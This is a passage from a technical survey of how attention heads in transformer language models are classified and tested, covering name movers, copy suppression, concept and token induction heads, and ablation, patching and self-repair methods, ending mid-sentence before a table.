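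They developed a method called path patching to find the heads that change the answer directly. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they ran the original sentence again, but replaced one head's contribution to the logits with its contribution from the altered sentence, while holding every other head's output at its original value. If the logit difference falls, the head's original output was raising the right name relative to the wrong one, and if the difference rises, the head was lowering it.

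Only a few heads made a large difference. Replacing L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0), L9H9 or L10H0 caused a large drop, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 caused a large rise, so they called these heads negative name movers.

At the end of the sentence, the name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name. The more attention they place on a name, the more they write in the direction that raises its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues report that the negative name movers share all these properties, except that they write in the opposite direction.

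They checked the sign using the OV matrices. For each head, they took the residual vector at a name's position after the first layer's MLP, multiplied it by the OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. For the negative heads, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix before multiplying.

| | Name movers | Negative name movers |
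|---|---|---|
| Heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Logit difference after path patching | Falls | Rises |
| Copy score | Above 95% | 98%, with the sign reversed |
| Average head on the same test | Below 20% | 12% |

The pattern standard would put name movers and negative name movers close together at the position where the model produces the name. The pattern-and-OV standard separates them, although the copy score covers only names and doesn't show that one group's OV matrices are the negatives of the other's. The effect standard separates them most clearly, because removing a name mover makes the model worse at giving the right answer, while removing a negative name mover makes it better.

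The opposite signs appear on repeated sequences of random tokens as well as in sentences about giving. On the random sequences, most of the name movers raise the logit of the correct next token, while the negative name movers lower it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads let the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

A head's effect on a task can also change sign. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. L10H7 then had a positive direct effect, presumably because it was now lowering the giver's name more than the recipient's. The label "negative" therefore describes this head's effect on these sentences in an intact model, and anyone testing the effect standard has to specify which other heads are disabled.

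### L10H7 on ordinary text

The two groups attend alike on recipient sentences, but that doesn't show that their QK circuits respond to the same thing. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and found that its attention follows its own rule.

They call the head's main role copy suppression, and it has three steps. First, earlier parts of the model start to predict a token that has already appeared, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". Next, L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love". Finally, it lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of the right answer, "war". Half of the head's benefit to the model comes from the 5 percent of predictions where it makes the most difference. The researchers sampled from these predictions, and 80 percent of the sample fitted all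 three steps.

The last step depends on the OV circuit. McDougall and colleagues computed the head's table of token pairs, using each token's representation after the first MLP layer as the input. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among the ten that fall most. Many of the exceptions are words such as "of", "that" and "their". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 percent of cases. The most suppressed token was often a closely related one. For example, attending to "prisons" mainly suppressed "prison".

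For the second step, they tested the QK circuit with idealised inputs. Let u_s be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token s, and let e_t be the early representation of token t. The score

u_sᵀ W_QK e_t

shows how strongly a position where the model is predicting s would attend to an earlier t. If the head attends to whatever the model is about to predict, the score should be highest when t is the same token as s. That was so for 95.72 percent of tokens. A control with early representations on both sides suggested that the head is not simply matching a token to earlier copies of itself.

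Name movers don't behave this way. On the same test, the matching token's median rank was 561 at best, which is far better than chance in a vocabulary of about 50,000 but far from first. Their preference for the recipient has a different source, which Wang and colleagues traced to four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads write a signal into the name movers' queries that steers their attention away from the name that appears twice.

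So the name movers attend to "Mary" because the sentence repeats the other name, while the negative name movers attend to her because the model has begun to predict "Mary". That prediction comes largely from the name movers in layer 9. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding output from sentences about unrelated people, the negative heads attended to the two names about equally. The difference between their attention to the recipient and to the giver's first mention fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10.

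This resembles the earlier headline example, where two heads agree only because they happen to have the same target in the test sentences. The name movers and the negative heads attend almost alike on recipient sentences. Over all text, they fail the pattern standard as well as the others. They also fail the place standard, because some of the name movers supply the negative heads with input. GPT-2 small therefore has no exact match for the earlier toy pair, in which the second head was the first with its output reversed.

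The same finding may explain the "anti-copying prefix-search" heads that Olsson and colleagues found. L10H7 ranks first in GPT-2 small both for suppressing the recipient's name and for this reversed induction. On repeated random tokens, once induction heads predict B, a copy-suppression head would attend to B because of that prediction. It would then get a high prefix-matching score even though its QK circuit doesn't match the earlier A.

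McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression accounts for. They kept the head's output only where it attended to one of the 5 percent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of that output, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit, and replaced the rest with averages. Together, the two restrictions preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect, measured by how far the model's predictions moved. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 percent, and restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2 percent.

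Each restriction alone also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score on just one does not distinguish L10H7, although it scored highest on the two together. The figure for L10H7 fell from 76.9 to 45 percent when the researchers measured absolute changes in loss instead.

The idealised QK test also captures only part of how the query determines the head's attention. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed that attention using only the component of the query along each candidate token's u direction, they recovered 25 percent of the head's effect. Adding related words and a learned correction for each token raised this to 61 percent. They don't know what the rest of the query represents, but it comes largely from the same name movers. The conclusion that the two groups have different QK circuits holds without knowing this, because the name movers fail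 the idealised test and the replacement experiment used the model's real activations.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Heads can also differ in the kind of information they take from similar places. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

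Their test uses words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a series of random tokens, "waxwing", the same random tokens again, and then "w". The model should continue with "ax". In a corrupted version, the first half contains other tokens, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took each head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w", and patched it into the corrupted run. The head's concept score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax", averaged over 1,024 names and phrases.

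A head that copies only the next token would supply "w" at that point, so a head that makes "ax", the token after it, more likely is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find token induction heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of words and measured how much the probability of the next token rose.

Because the model predicts "ax" one position after the patch, the concept head's output can affect that prediction only if a head in a later layer carries it forward. A score based on direct effects, such as the copying score used by Olsson and colleagues, would not measure this indirect effect.

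The two scores were uncorrelated across heads, and the top heads on each hardly overlapped. As a control, Feucht and colleagues checked whether any head raised the probability of a random token two places ahead. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the concept heads do not simply copy longer strings.

The two kinds of head also attend to slightly different positions. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into three tokens, token heads attend to the first and concept heads attend to the last. Across heads in that model, the token score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of the word. (The researchers weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, so the exact figures depend partly on each head's internal coordinates.)

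To find out what each group is for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, such as the English translations. They then ablated the top heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
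| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can copy English words by either route, so it can still copy them after either ablation. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

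Concept heads and token heads attend to different ends of a word, so the pattern standard distinguishes them on words of several tokens. A single-token word has only one end, so both kinds should attend to the same position. Feucht and colleagues repeated the ablations with word length held fixed. On single-token words, ablating concept heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that the heads aren't interchangeable even when they attend to the same position, although token heads may also help with translation when every word is a single token.

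Patching shows more directly what the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted the outputs of its top 80 concept heads into its run on a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, so the heads had evidently supplied a meaning without specifying a language.

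The follow-up *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) compares what the two groups extract from the same input. It adds up the OV matrices of the top concept heads to make a "concept lens", and does the same with the token heads to make a "token lens". Applying a lens to a residual vector gives the total output its heads would write if they were all in the same layer and attended only to that position. The concept lens extracts information about a word's meaning, and the token lens extracts information about its written form. The calculation does not use the attention pattern, so this difference must come from the OV matrices.

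The groups are not perfectly separate. L11H2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token score but also attends noticeably to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token scores earlier in training. Sorting every head into one group or the other would miss these cases.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In the second half of the translation experiment, Feucht and colleagues patched function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. When they moved these outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but gave it in English, so different groups of heads carry the word and the task.

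Researchers have credited both induction heads and function-vector heads with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found induction heads using the usual attention score on repeated random tokens. For function-vector heads, they used an intervention:

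1. Average a head's output over prompts that each give ten correct examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In seven models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two sets overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. Yet in most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

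Both findings are less definite than they sound. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so its top 2 percent is a single head, and finding no overlap there means very little. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 100 heads rank above one at the 90th percentile. Since most heads score low on both measures, a head at that rank could still have a fairly low score.

The scores also measure different things, because the induction score uses only a head's attention and the function-vector score uses only its effect. A head could rank high on both by attending like an induction head and writing a representation of the task. The low overlap therefore shows that few heads rank near the top on both scores, not that induction heads and function-vector heads have different attention patterns.

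When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks given by example fell more than when they ablated random heads. But some of those induction heads also had high function-vector scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. A researcher who looked only at the attention score would have credited induction heads in general with an effect that came mainly from heads that scored high on both measures.

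The effect standard also needs a stated measure. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage on this measure than ablating function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Two heads might seem equally unimportant on one measure and differ sharply on the other.

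The same head can belong to different kinds at different checkpoints in training. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads, with induction scores that rose early and then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

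### One source of previous-token attention in several heads

The heads described so far attend alike for different reasons, or only on some inputs. The previous-token heads studied by Bushnaq and colleagues have more in common, because much of their attention comes from the same part of the weights. The model they studied has 67 million parameters and four layers, with six heads of dimension 128 per layer.

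They split each weight matrix of a layer, covering all its heads together rather than one at a time, into a sum of rank-1 pieces called subcomponents. They trained the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any given text, and so that weakening or removing the others in any combination should leave its output unchanged, even for combinations an optimiser selects to do the most damage. The 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model uses around 205 at each position.

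A query subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream, a_c, and writes a vector u_c^h into the query of each head h. A key subcomponent likewise reads b_k and writes w_k^h. The attention score between positions i and j in head h is then, up to a constant factor,

Σ_{c,k} (a_cᵀ x_i) (u_c^hᵀ R w_k^h) (b_kᵀ x_j)

where R is the rotation that encodes distance. The first and last factors are the same for every head, and only the middle one depends on h. A single pair of subcomponents can therefore produce similar attention in several heads at once.

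In one pair of query and key subcomponents in the second layer, the model uses the query subcomponent on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8 percent, so the pair is active almost regardless of content. In several heads, its contribution to the attention score is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. The strongest previous-token head in the layer gives the previous token about 60 percent of its attention, but many of the other heads also give it a substantial share.

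Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated query subcomponents one at a time. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other had no distinguishable effect. This result alone doesn't show that the pair is responsible, because the same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. But on individual prompts, removing only the pair's contribution to the attention scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens across heads.

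The decomposition is approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the subcomponents they had identified as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. This is a reason to be cautious about fine details, but probably not about an effect as large as this one.

To test whether heads that attend to the previous token for the same reason also carry the same information, the researchers compared the read and write subspaces of five of the six heads, leaving out one that hardly takes part. They gave more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary, and compared the overlaps with those of random matrices weighted the same way.

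The read subspaces overlapped about as much as chance would predict or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. The strongest previous-token head had near-chance read overlap with two of the others and much less with the rest. Its whole OV matrix resembled that of one other head more than chance would predict, but the two heads wrote to quite different subspaces.

Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects "very weak" and say only that they weakly suggest that the heads read different information. They propose that the heads might do this because several heads together can read more of the residual stream than one could. Elhage and colleagues made a similar suggestion about heads with matching patterns. Six heads of dimension 128 could in principle divide a 768-dimensional stream among themselves without overlap.

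Near-chance overlap is decent evidence that the heads are not spare copies of one another, because copies would overlap almost completely. But it is poor evidence that they divide the work between them, since unrelated matrices would overlap about as little. To show that they do, someone would have to identify what information each head carries and which later components use it.

The heads do not meet the pattern standard exactly, because the pair of subcomponents contributes different amounts in different heads and other subcomponents add to their scores. They fail the pattern-and-OV standard by a wide margin. The overlap figures don't show whether they meet the effect standard, since two heads could read different directions and still affect the logits equally. The figures don't show whether they meet the place standard either. The heads share some of the weights that direct their attention,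 but they could still draw on different earlier components, and the overlaps don't identify which later components read each head's output.

### Matching by rhyme and copying literally

Heads can also find their targets in different ways but treat them alike. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In one poem, the head attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't appeared before, so an ordinary induction head would have nothing to match.

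To see why the head attends there, the researchers broke its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the attended position. Features are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties. In a literal induction head, the main pair would be "the current token is X" and "this token follows X". The poetry head matches rhymes instead of tokens. Its main pair combined an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

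Luger and colleagues broke down the head's output in the same way. The largest term linked "the current token is a line break" at the attended position with a feature that makes the model predict a line break. An induction head that copied a line break would do the same. They conclude that the difference from literal induction "lives entirely in QK". They also found heads that match opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, or items in the same position in two lists.

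On this text, the poetry head and a literal induction head are different kinds by the pattern standard, and therefore by the pattern-and-OV standard, even though their OV circuits do the same thing with a line break. They also differ here by the effect standard, because only the poetry head can use the rhyme to predict that the line is about to end. Under the place standard, they need different inputs, because the poetry head depends on earlier components that represent how words sound.

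The poetry head and a literal induction head may be harder to tell apart on a text with exact repetition. The poetry head also attends from the second "I'm" in a text to the token after the first, as a literal induction head would. An induction score counts these matches but not the rhymes, so it would understate how often the head does something like induction.

The claim that the two kinds of head copy in the same way is based on the largest features in worked examples, not on a comparison of whole OV matrices, so the heads could still copy other tokens differently. But if the claim holds more widely, grouping heads by their OV circuits alone would put the poetry head with the literal induction heads and miss the rhyme, its most distinctive trait.

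## Tests that remove a head or hold its attention fixed

Much of the evidence about name movers, concept heads and sink heads comes from experiments that change a head while the model runs. Removing a head's whole output tests its attention pattern and its OV circuit together. Other interventions change only one of the two, or only what the head sends to one later component.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

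An ablation replaces the vector that a head writes and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The usual replacements are:

- a vector of zeros (zero ablation)
- the head's average output over some set of texts (mean ablation)
- the head's output on another text, chosen at random (resample ablation)

Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including any constant part that later layers rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what varies from text to text. A head that wrote the same vector on every text could therefore seem important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that mean ablation is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. Redwood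 Research used it in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, replacing the outputs of a two-layer model's induction heads with their outputs on other, randomly chosen sequences.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all three methods push a model by an amount the researcher doesn't control. They study pairs of statements, one true and one false, and follow the activation of a single neuron or of a single direction in a head's weights. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model has read. They measure any replacement value v by its "dose":

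λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on this one. For the true statement, Δ = −2, so the original value of 5 has a dose of 1 and the false statement's value of 3 has a dose of −1. Zero ablation has a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4, so it pushes the activation far past its value for "false" instead of only removing the information. Mean ablation has a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose activations are close together, because Δ is then small.

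Papers also name these methods differently. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), "mean-ablating" a head means making it attend equally to every available position. The head still reads the current text and applies its OV matrix. In the "the cat sat" example, equal weights would change the weighted sum of the values from 1.5 to 8/3, or about 2.7. This tests the head's attention pattern, whereas ordinary mean ablation tests the whole head.

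### Removing a head but keeping later attention patterns

A head can affect later heads by changing where they attend or by changing what they carry. To separate these effects, Olsson and colleagues used a pattern-preserving ablation:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and make every head use its saved pattern.

The missing output can then change the values that later heads carry, but not their queries, keys or attention. In a model with only attention layers, removing a head this way subtracts from the logits every term that passes through it, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. In a model with MLPs, the calculation is not linear, because the missing output also changes the MLPs' inputs.

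Pattern-preserving ablation separates the two heads of the idealised induction circuit described earlier, which meet the effect standard under full ablation. When the patterns are held fixed, removing the induction head still destroys the prediction, but removing the previous-token head does nothing, because the saved pattern already has the induction head attending to B. Two heads can therefore have the same effect under one type of ablation and different effects under the other. Comparing the two results for a head shows how much of its effect comes from changing where later heads attend.

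Olsson and colleagues used this method on small attention-only models and found that almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They consider the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they didn't ablate heads in their larger models.

### Patching the pattern or the values

The simplest case is patching a head's whole output. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), each patch replaces one query head's weighted mixture of values just before the output matrix, so the method works even when several heads share a value matrix. One control takes the patch from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, to check whether the effect depends on the tokens. A second control patches randomly chosen heads.

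To test only one half of a head, a researcher can take its attention weights from one run and its values from another. Suppose the head from "the cat sat" has these weights and values on two texts:

- On text 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the values are 3, 1 and 4.
- On text 2, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values are 5, 1 and 4.

| Weights from | Values from | Weighted sum | Change |
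|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | Text 1 | 1.5 | – |
| Text 2 | Text 1 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| Text 1 | Text 2 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| Text 2 | Text 2 | 3.7 | +2.2 |

Patching the pattern adds 1.0 and patching the values adds 0.2, but patching both adds 2.2. The remaining 1.0 is the product of the two changes at the first position, where the weight rises by 0.5 and the value by 2, so neither patch alone includes it.

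*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits the change in a head's output exactly into two terms:

Δh = W_O Σ_j a_j^new Δv_j + W_O Σ_j Δa_j v_j^old

Here a_j is the attention weight on position j, v_j is the value there, and Δ marks the change between runs. This formula counts the joint effect as part of the change in values, so in the example the values account for 1.2 and the pattern for 1.0. An equally correct formula multiplies the old weights by the change in values and the new values by the change in weights, so that the pattern accounts for 2.0 and the values for only 0.2. A claim that a head's effect comes "mostly from its attention" may therefore depend on how the researcher split the change.

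In one of the four settings in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), patching only the attention pattern gave a recovery score of 0.35, while patching only what the heads wrote gave 0.88. In another setting, both patches had substantial effects. According to the paper, the two scores do not add up to the complete effect.

A patch can also change only part of a pattern. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, recomputes one head's attention scores for the image tokens using keys from another image. The head's query, its scores for the text tokens and its values stay the same. The reverse patch supplies new values but keeps the original attention weights.

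The study also blocks attention to chosen tokens by giving them an extremely low score before the softmax. The head then divides all its attention among the remaining tokens. In "the cat sat", blocking "cat" raises the weights on the other two words from 0.1 to 0.5 each, and the weighted sum goes from 1.5 to 3.5. Deleting the contribution of "cat" with the other weights unchanged would have lowered the sum to 0.7. So blocking a token can change behaviour because the head now takes more from other tokens, even if the blocked token's own contribution didn't matter.

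### Path patching to a chosen reader

Wang and colleagues' path patching, described earlier, replaced a head's contribution to the logits. The same method can replace a head's contribution to one later head, here called the reader. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract the earlier head's original output from the reader's input and add its output from another text, without changing any other component's input. The reader's new output then continues through the model.

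The researcher can also limit the change to the queries, keys or values of the later head that reads the output. In an induction circuit, replacing the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys should break the match with the earlier A. Replacing only its contribution to the induction head's values should have much less effect. This intervention tests the place standard more directly than any other common one, because it shows which later component uses a head's output and how.

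The table summarises what each kind of intervention tests. Its last row is the subject of the next subsection.

| Intervention | Half of the head tested | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | Both together | The model relies on the head's output on these texts, after other components have reacted |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Both together, without the head's effect on later attention | The head supplies information that later components or the logits use |
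| Patching the pattern | QK circuit | Where the head attends matters, given these values |
| Patching the values | OV circuit | What the head carries matters, given this attention |
| Path patching to one reader | Both together, along one path | The reader uses the head's output through the chosen input |
| Replacing the pattern with a rule | QK circuit | The rule leaves out attention that matters; if nothing changes, the rule is adequate for these texts |

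Restoring a head also tests something different from removing it. A researcher can restore a head by patching its normal output into a run on a corrupted prompt, or remove it from a run on a normal prompt. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads by an estimate of how much restoring each one would help, then removes growing sets of the top heads to see whether behaviour changes. Restoring a head could help even though removing it has little effect, if another head normally supplies the same information.

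### Replacing a pattern with an idealised rule

If someone describes a head as attending to the previous token, the most direct test is to make it do exactly that. The researcher then compares the model's loss with its loss when the head is missing:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the rule) / (loss without the head − original loss)

For example, if removing a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 and the rule lowers it to 3.1, the rule recovers 80 percent of the increase.

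In the Redwood Research experiments mentioned earlier, a rule of attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent. The induction head also matches longer sequences, attending to C after A B C … A B, and adding this to the rule recovered another 10 percent. About a quarter of the difference was still missing, so the head's attention depends on more than these exact matches.

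The test covers only the attention pattern, because each head keeps its own OV matrix. The same rule could also recover 99 percent of the effect of a second previous-token head with the opposite output matrix.

The Redwood researchers examined the weights to learn what the previous-token head's output is for. Its OV matrix copies information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix translates it back into the usual representation of the token. This complements the replacement test, which explains where the previous-token head attends.

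### Heads whose patterns can stay fixed

Some heads attend in nearly the same way whatever the text is about. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. They left the models' weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

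Scores fell by 8 percent on average when every attention pattern was fixed, and in most cases they hardly fell when half were fixed. The better models' scores fell more, which suggests that these models make more use of attention that varies with the text.

For the smaller RoBERTa model, the researchers also tried other replacements:

| Replacement for every attention pattern | Judging grammar | Judging sentiment | Finding names |
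|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average pattern of each head | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Attention only to the current token | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Zeros, which remove the head | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

When each head's attention is fixed to its average pattern, the head still moves information between positions, and the model keeps most of its performance on finding names. If the heads attend only to the current token, their OV matrices still operate, but the model does no better than with the heads removed. So these heads need a suitable pattern, even if it doesn't need to change with the text.

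Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, fixed patterns during the training of language models. Halfway through, they measured how much each head's pattern varied across sample texts and selected the heads that varied least. They gave each selected head a fixed pattern built from two lists of numbers, α for each absolute position and ρ for each distance:

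P_ij = exp(α_j + ρ_{i−j}) / Z_i, for every j up to i

Z_i makes the weights in row i sum to 1. The pattern can favour the first token or recent tokens, for example, but it can't depend on what the tokens are. The value and output matrices continue to train.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only slightly:

| Model size | A quarter of heads fixed | Half of heads fixed |
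|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | +0.77% | +2.49% |
| 1 billion parameters | +0.51% | +2.03% |

Fixing attention patterns does much less harm if training continues afterward. When Li and colleagues fixed the patterns of a quarter of the heads in the smaller model, it did about 0.7 percent worse if they fixed them between 25 and 60 percent of the way through training, but 8.2 percent worse if they did so after training. The small figures therefore show that a model can learn to manage with fixed patterns, while the 8.2 percent is a better guide to how much the finished model was using the variation in its patterns.

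A head whose pattern hardly varies can still be important. In another comparison, Li and colleagues fixed the patterns of half the heads in the smaller model, which raised perplexity by 2.50 percent. Removing those heads instead raised it by 3.03 percent. But with the same number of training tokens, the difference is only about half a percentage point, so the rest of the model made up for most of what the removed heads would have contributed. Fixing the patterns of randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, raised perplexity by 3.63 percent.

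The selected heads are probably not mainly previous-token heads. They spread their attention more widely than other heads in the same layers, with 19 percent of it on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41 percent for the others. The selection method favours diffuse attention because small weights can't vary by much.

Once a head's attention pattern is fixed, its output depends on the text only through the OV circuit. If two heads in the same layer had the same fixed pattern, the merger described earlier would be exact on every text.

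### When other heads compensate

An ablation measures what the model loses after its other components have changed their outputs in response, which can hide most of a head's contribution. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small's recipient task, and the difference between the right and wrong names' logits fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

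To check whether this increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads' outputs at their original values. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing them individually, so a researcher who tested these heads one at a time would seriously underestimate their combined effect.

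Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can't always identify a backup. They construct two components that have the same activations and gradients, and no effect when removed individually. Only one of the two becomes important after the main components are removed.

One way to find backup heads is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. The ranking's score is how often it places a documented backup above a head that isn't one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This method scored 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

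Researchers disagree about what happens during this "self-repair". Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single ablation can't distinguish a component that becomes active from one that was already opposing the removed signal. If a component normally lowers the correct answer's logit in proportion to the signal, removing the signal also removes that reduction, which looks like repair.

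To separate these explanations, they changed the signal gradually. They then measured how much another direction r in the model's weights supported the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r marks a counterweight. Of the 81 directions tested in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted most of the variation at intermediate doses left out of the fit. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

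A gradual response is more likely than a sudden switch in these cases. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups contribute more as they removed more name movers. But the rest of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from true-or-false questions, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a straight line.

Both kinds of response may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Backup heads then contributed more, while copy suppression weakened almost to nothing. The backup heads hardly responded when the study removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, so losing that input isn't enough to trigger them.

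Layer normalisation can also make a model seem to repair itself, because removing one output changes how much the model rescales the others. This rescaling doesn't explain the backups here, since Gong and colleagues' score for finding them rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when the scale was held fixed.

Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can also shift an MLP's input and break some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. A single ablation would then exaggerate the head's importance. If an MLP uses two heads but works reasonably well with either one, ablating only one of them would understate its importance.

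The choice of measure can even reverse the result. In their small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve their measure of in-context learning, which compares the model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. They attribute this to tokens that can be predicted both from general knowledge and from repetition in the text. When ablation damages the model's general knowledge, repetition has more to contribute, so the score improves although the model has become worse.

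### Testing heads jointly with causal head gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, instead of removing heads one at a time. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together to improve its predictions on a task.

A head with no effect could end up with any gate value. Nam and colleagues therefore continue the fitting in two ways, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. They compare the final values, G⁺ and G⁻:

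| Role | G⁺, with pressure to open | G⁻, with pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

The experiments used four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ten random seeds for each fit. As predicted, when heads were removed in order of their scores, the models got worse without facilitating heads, improved without interfering heads, and stayed about the same without irrelevant ones.

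The roles often changed between fits, however. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of heads that counted as facilitating were:

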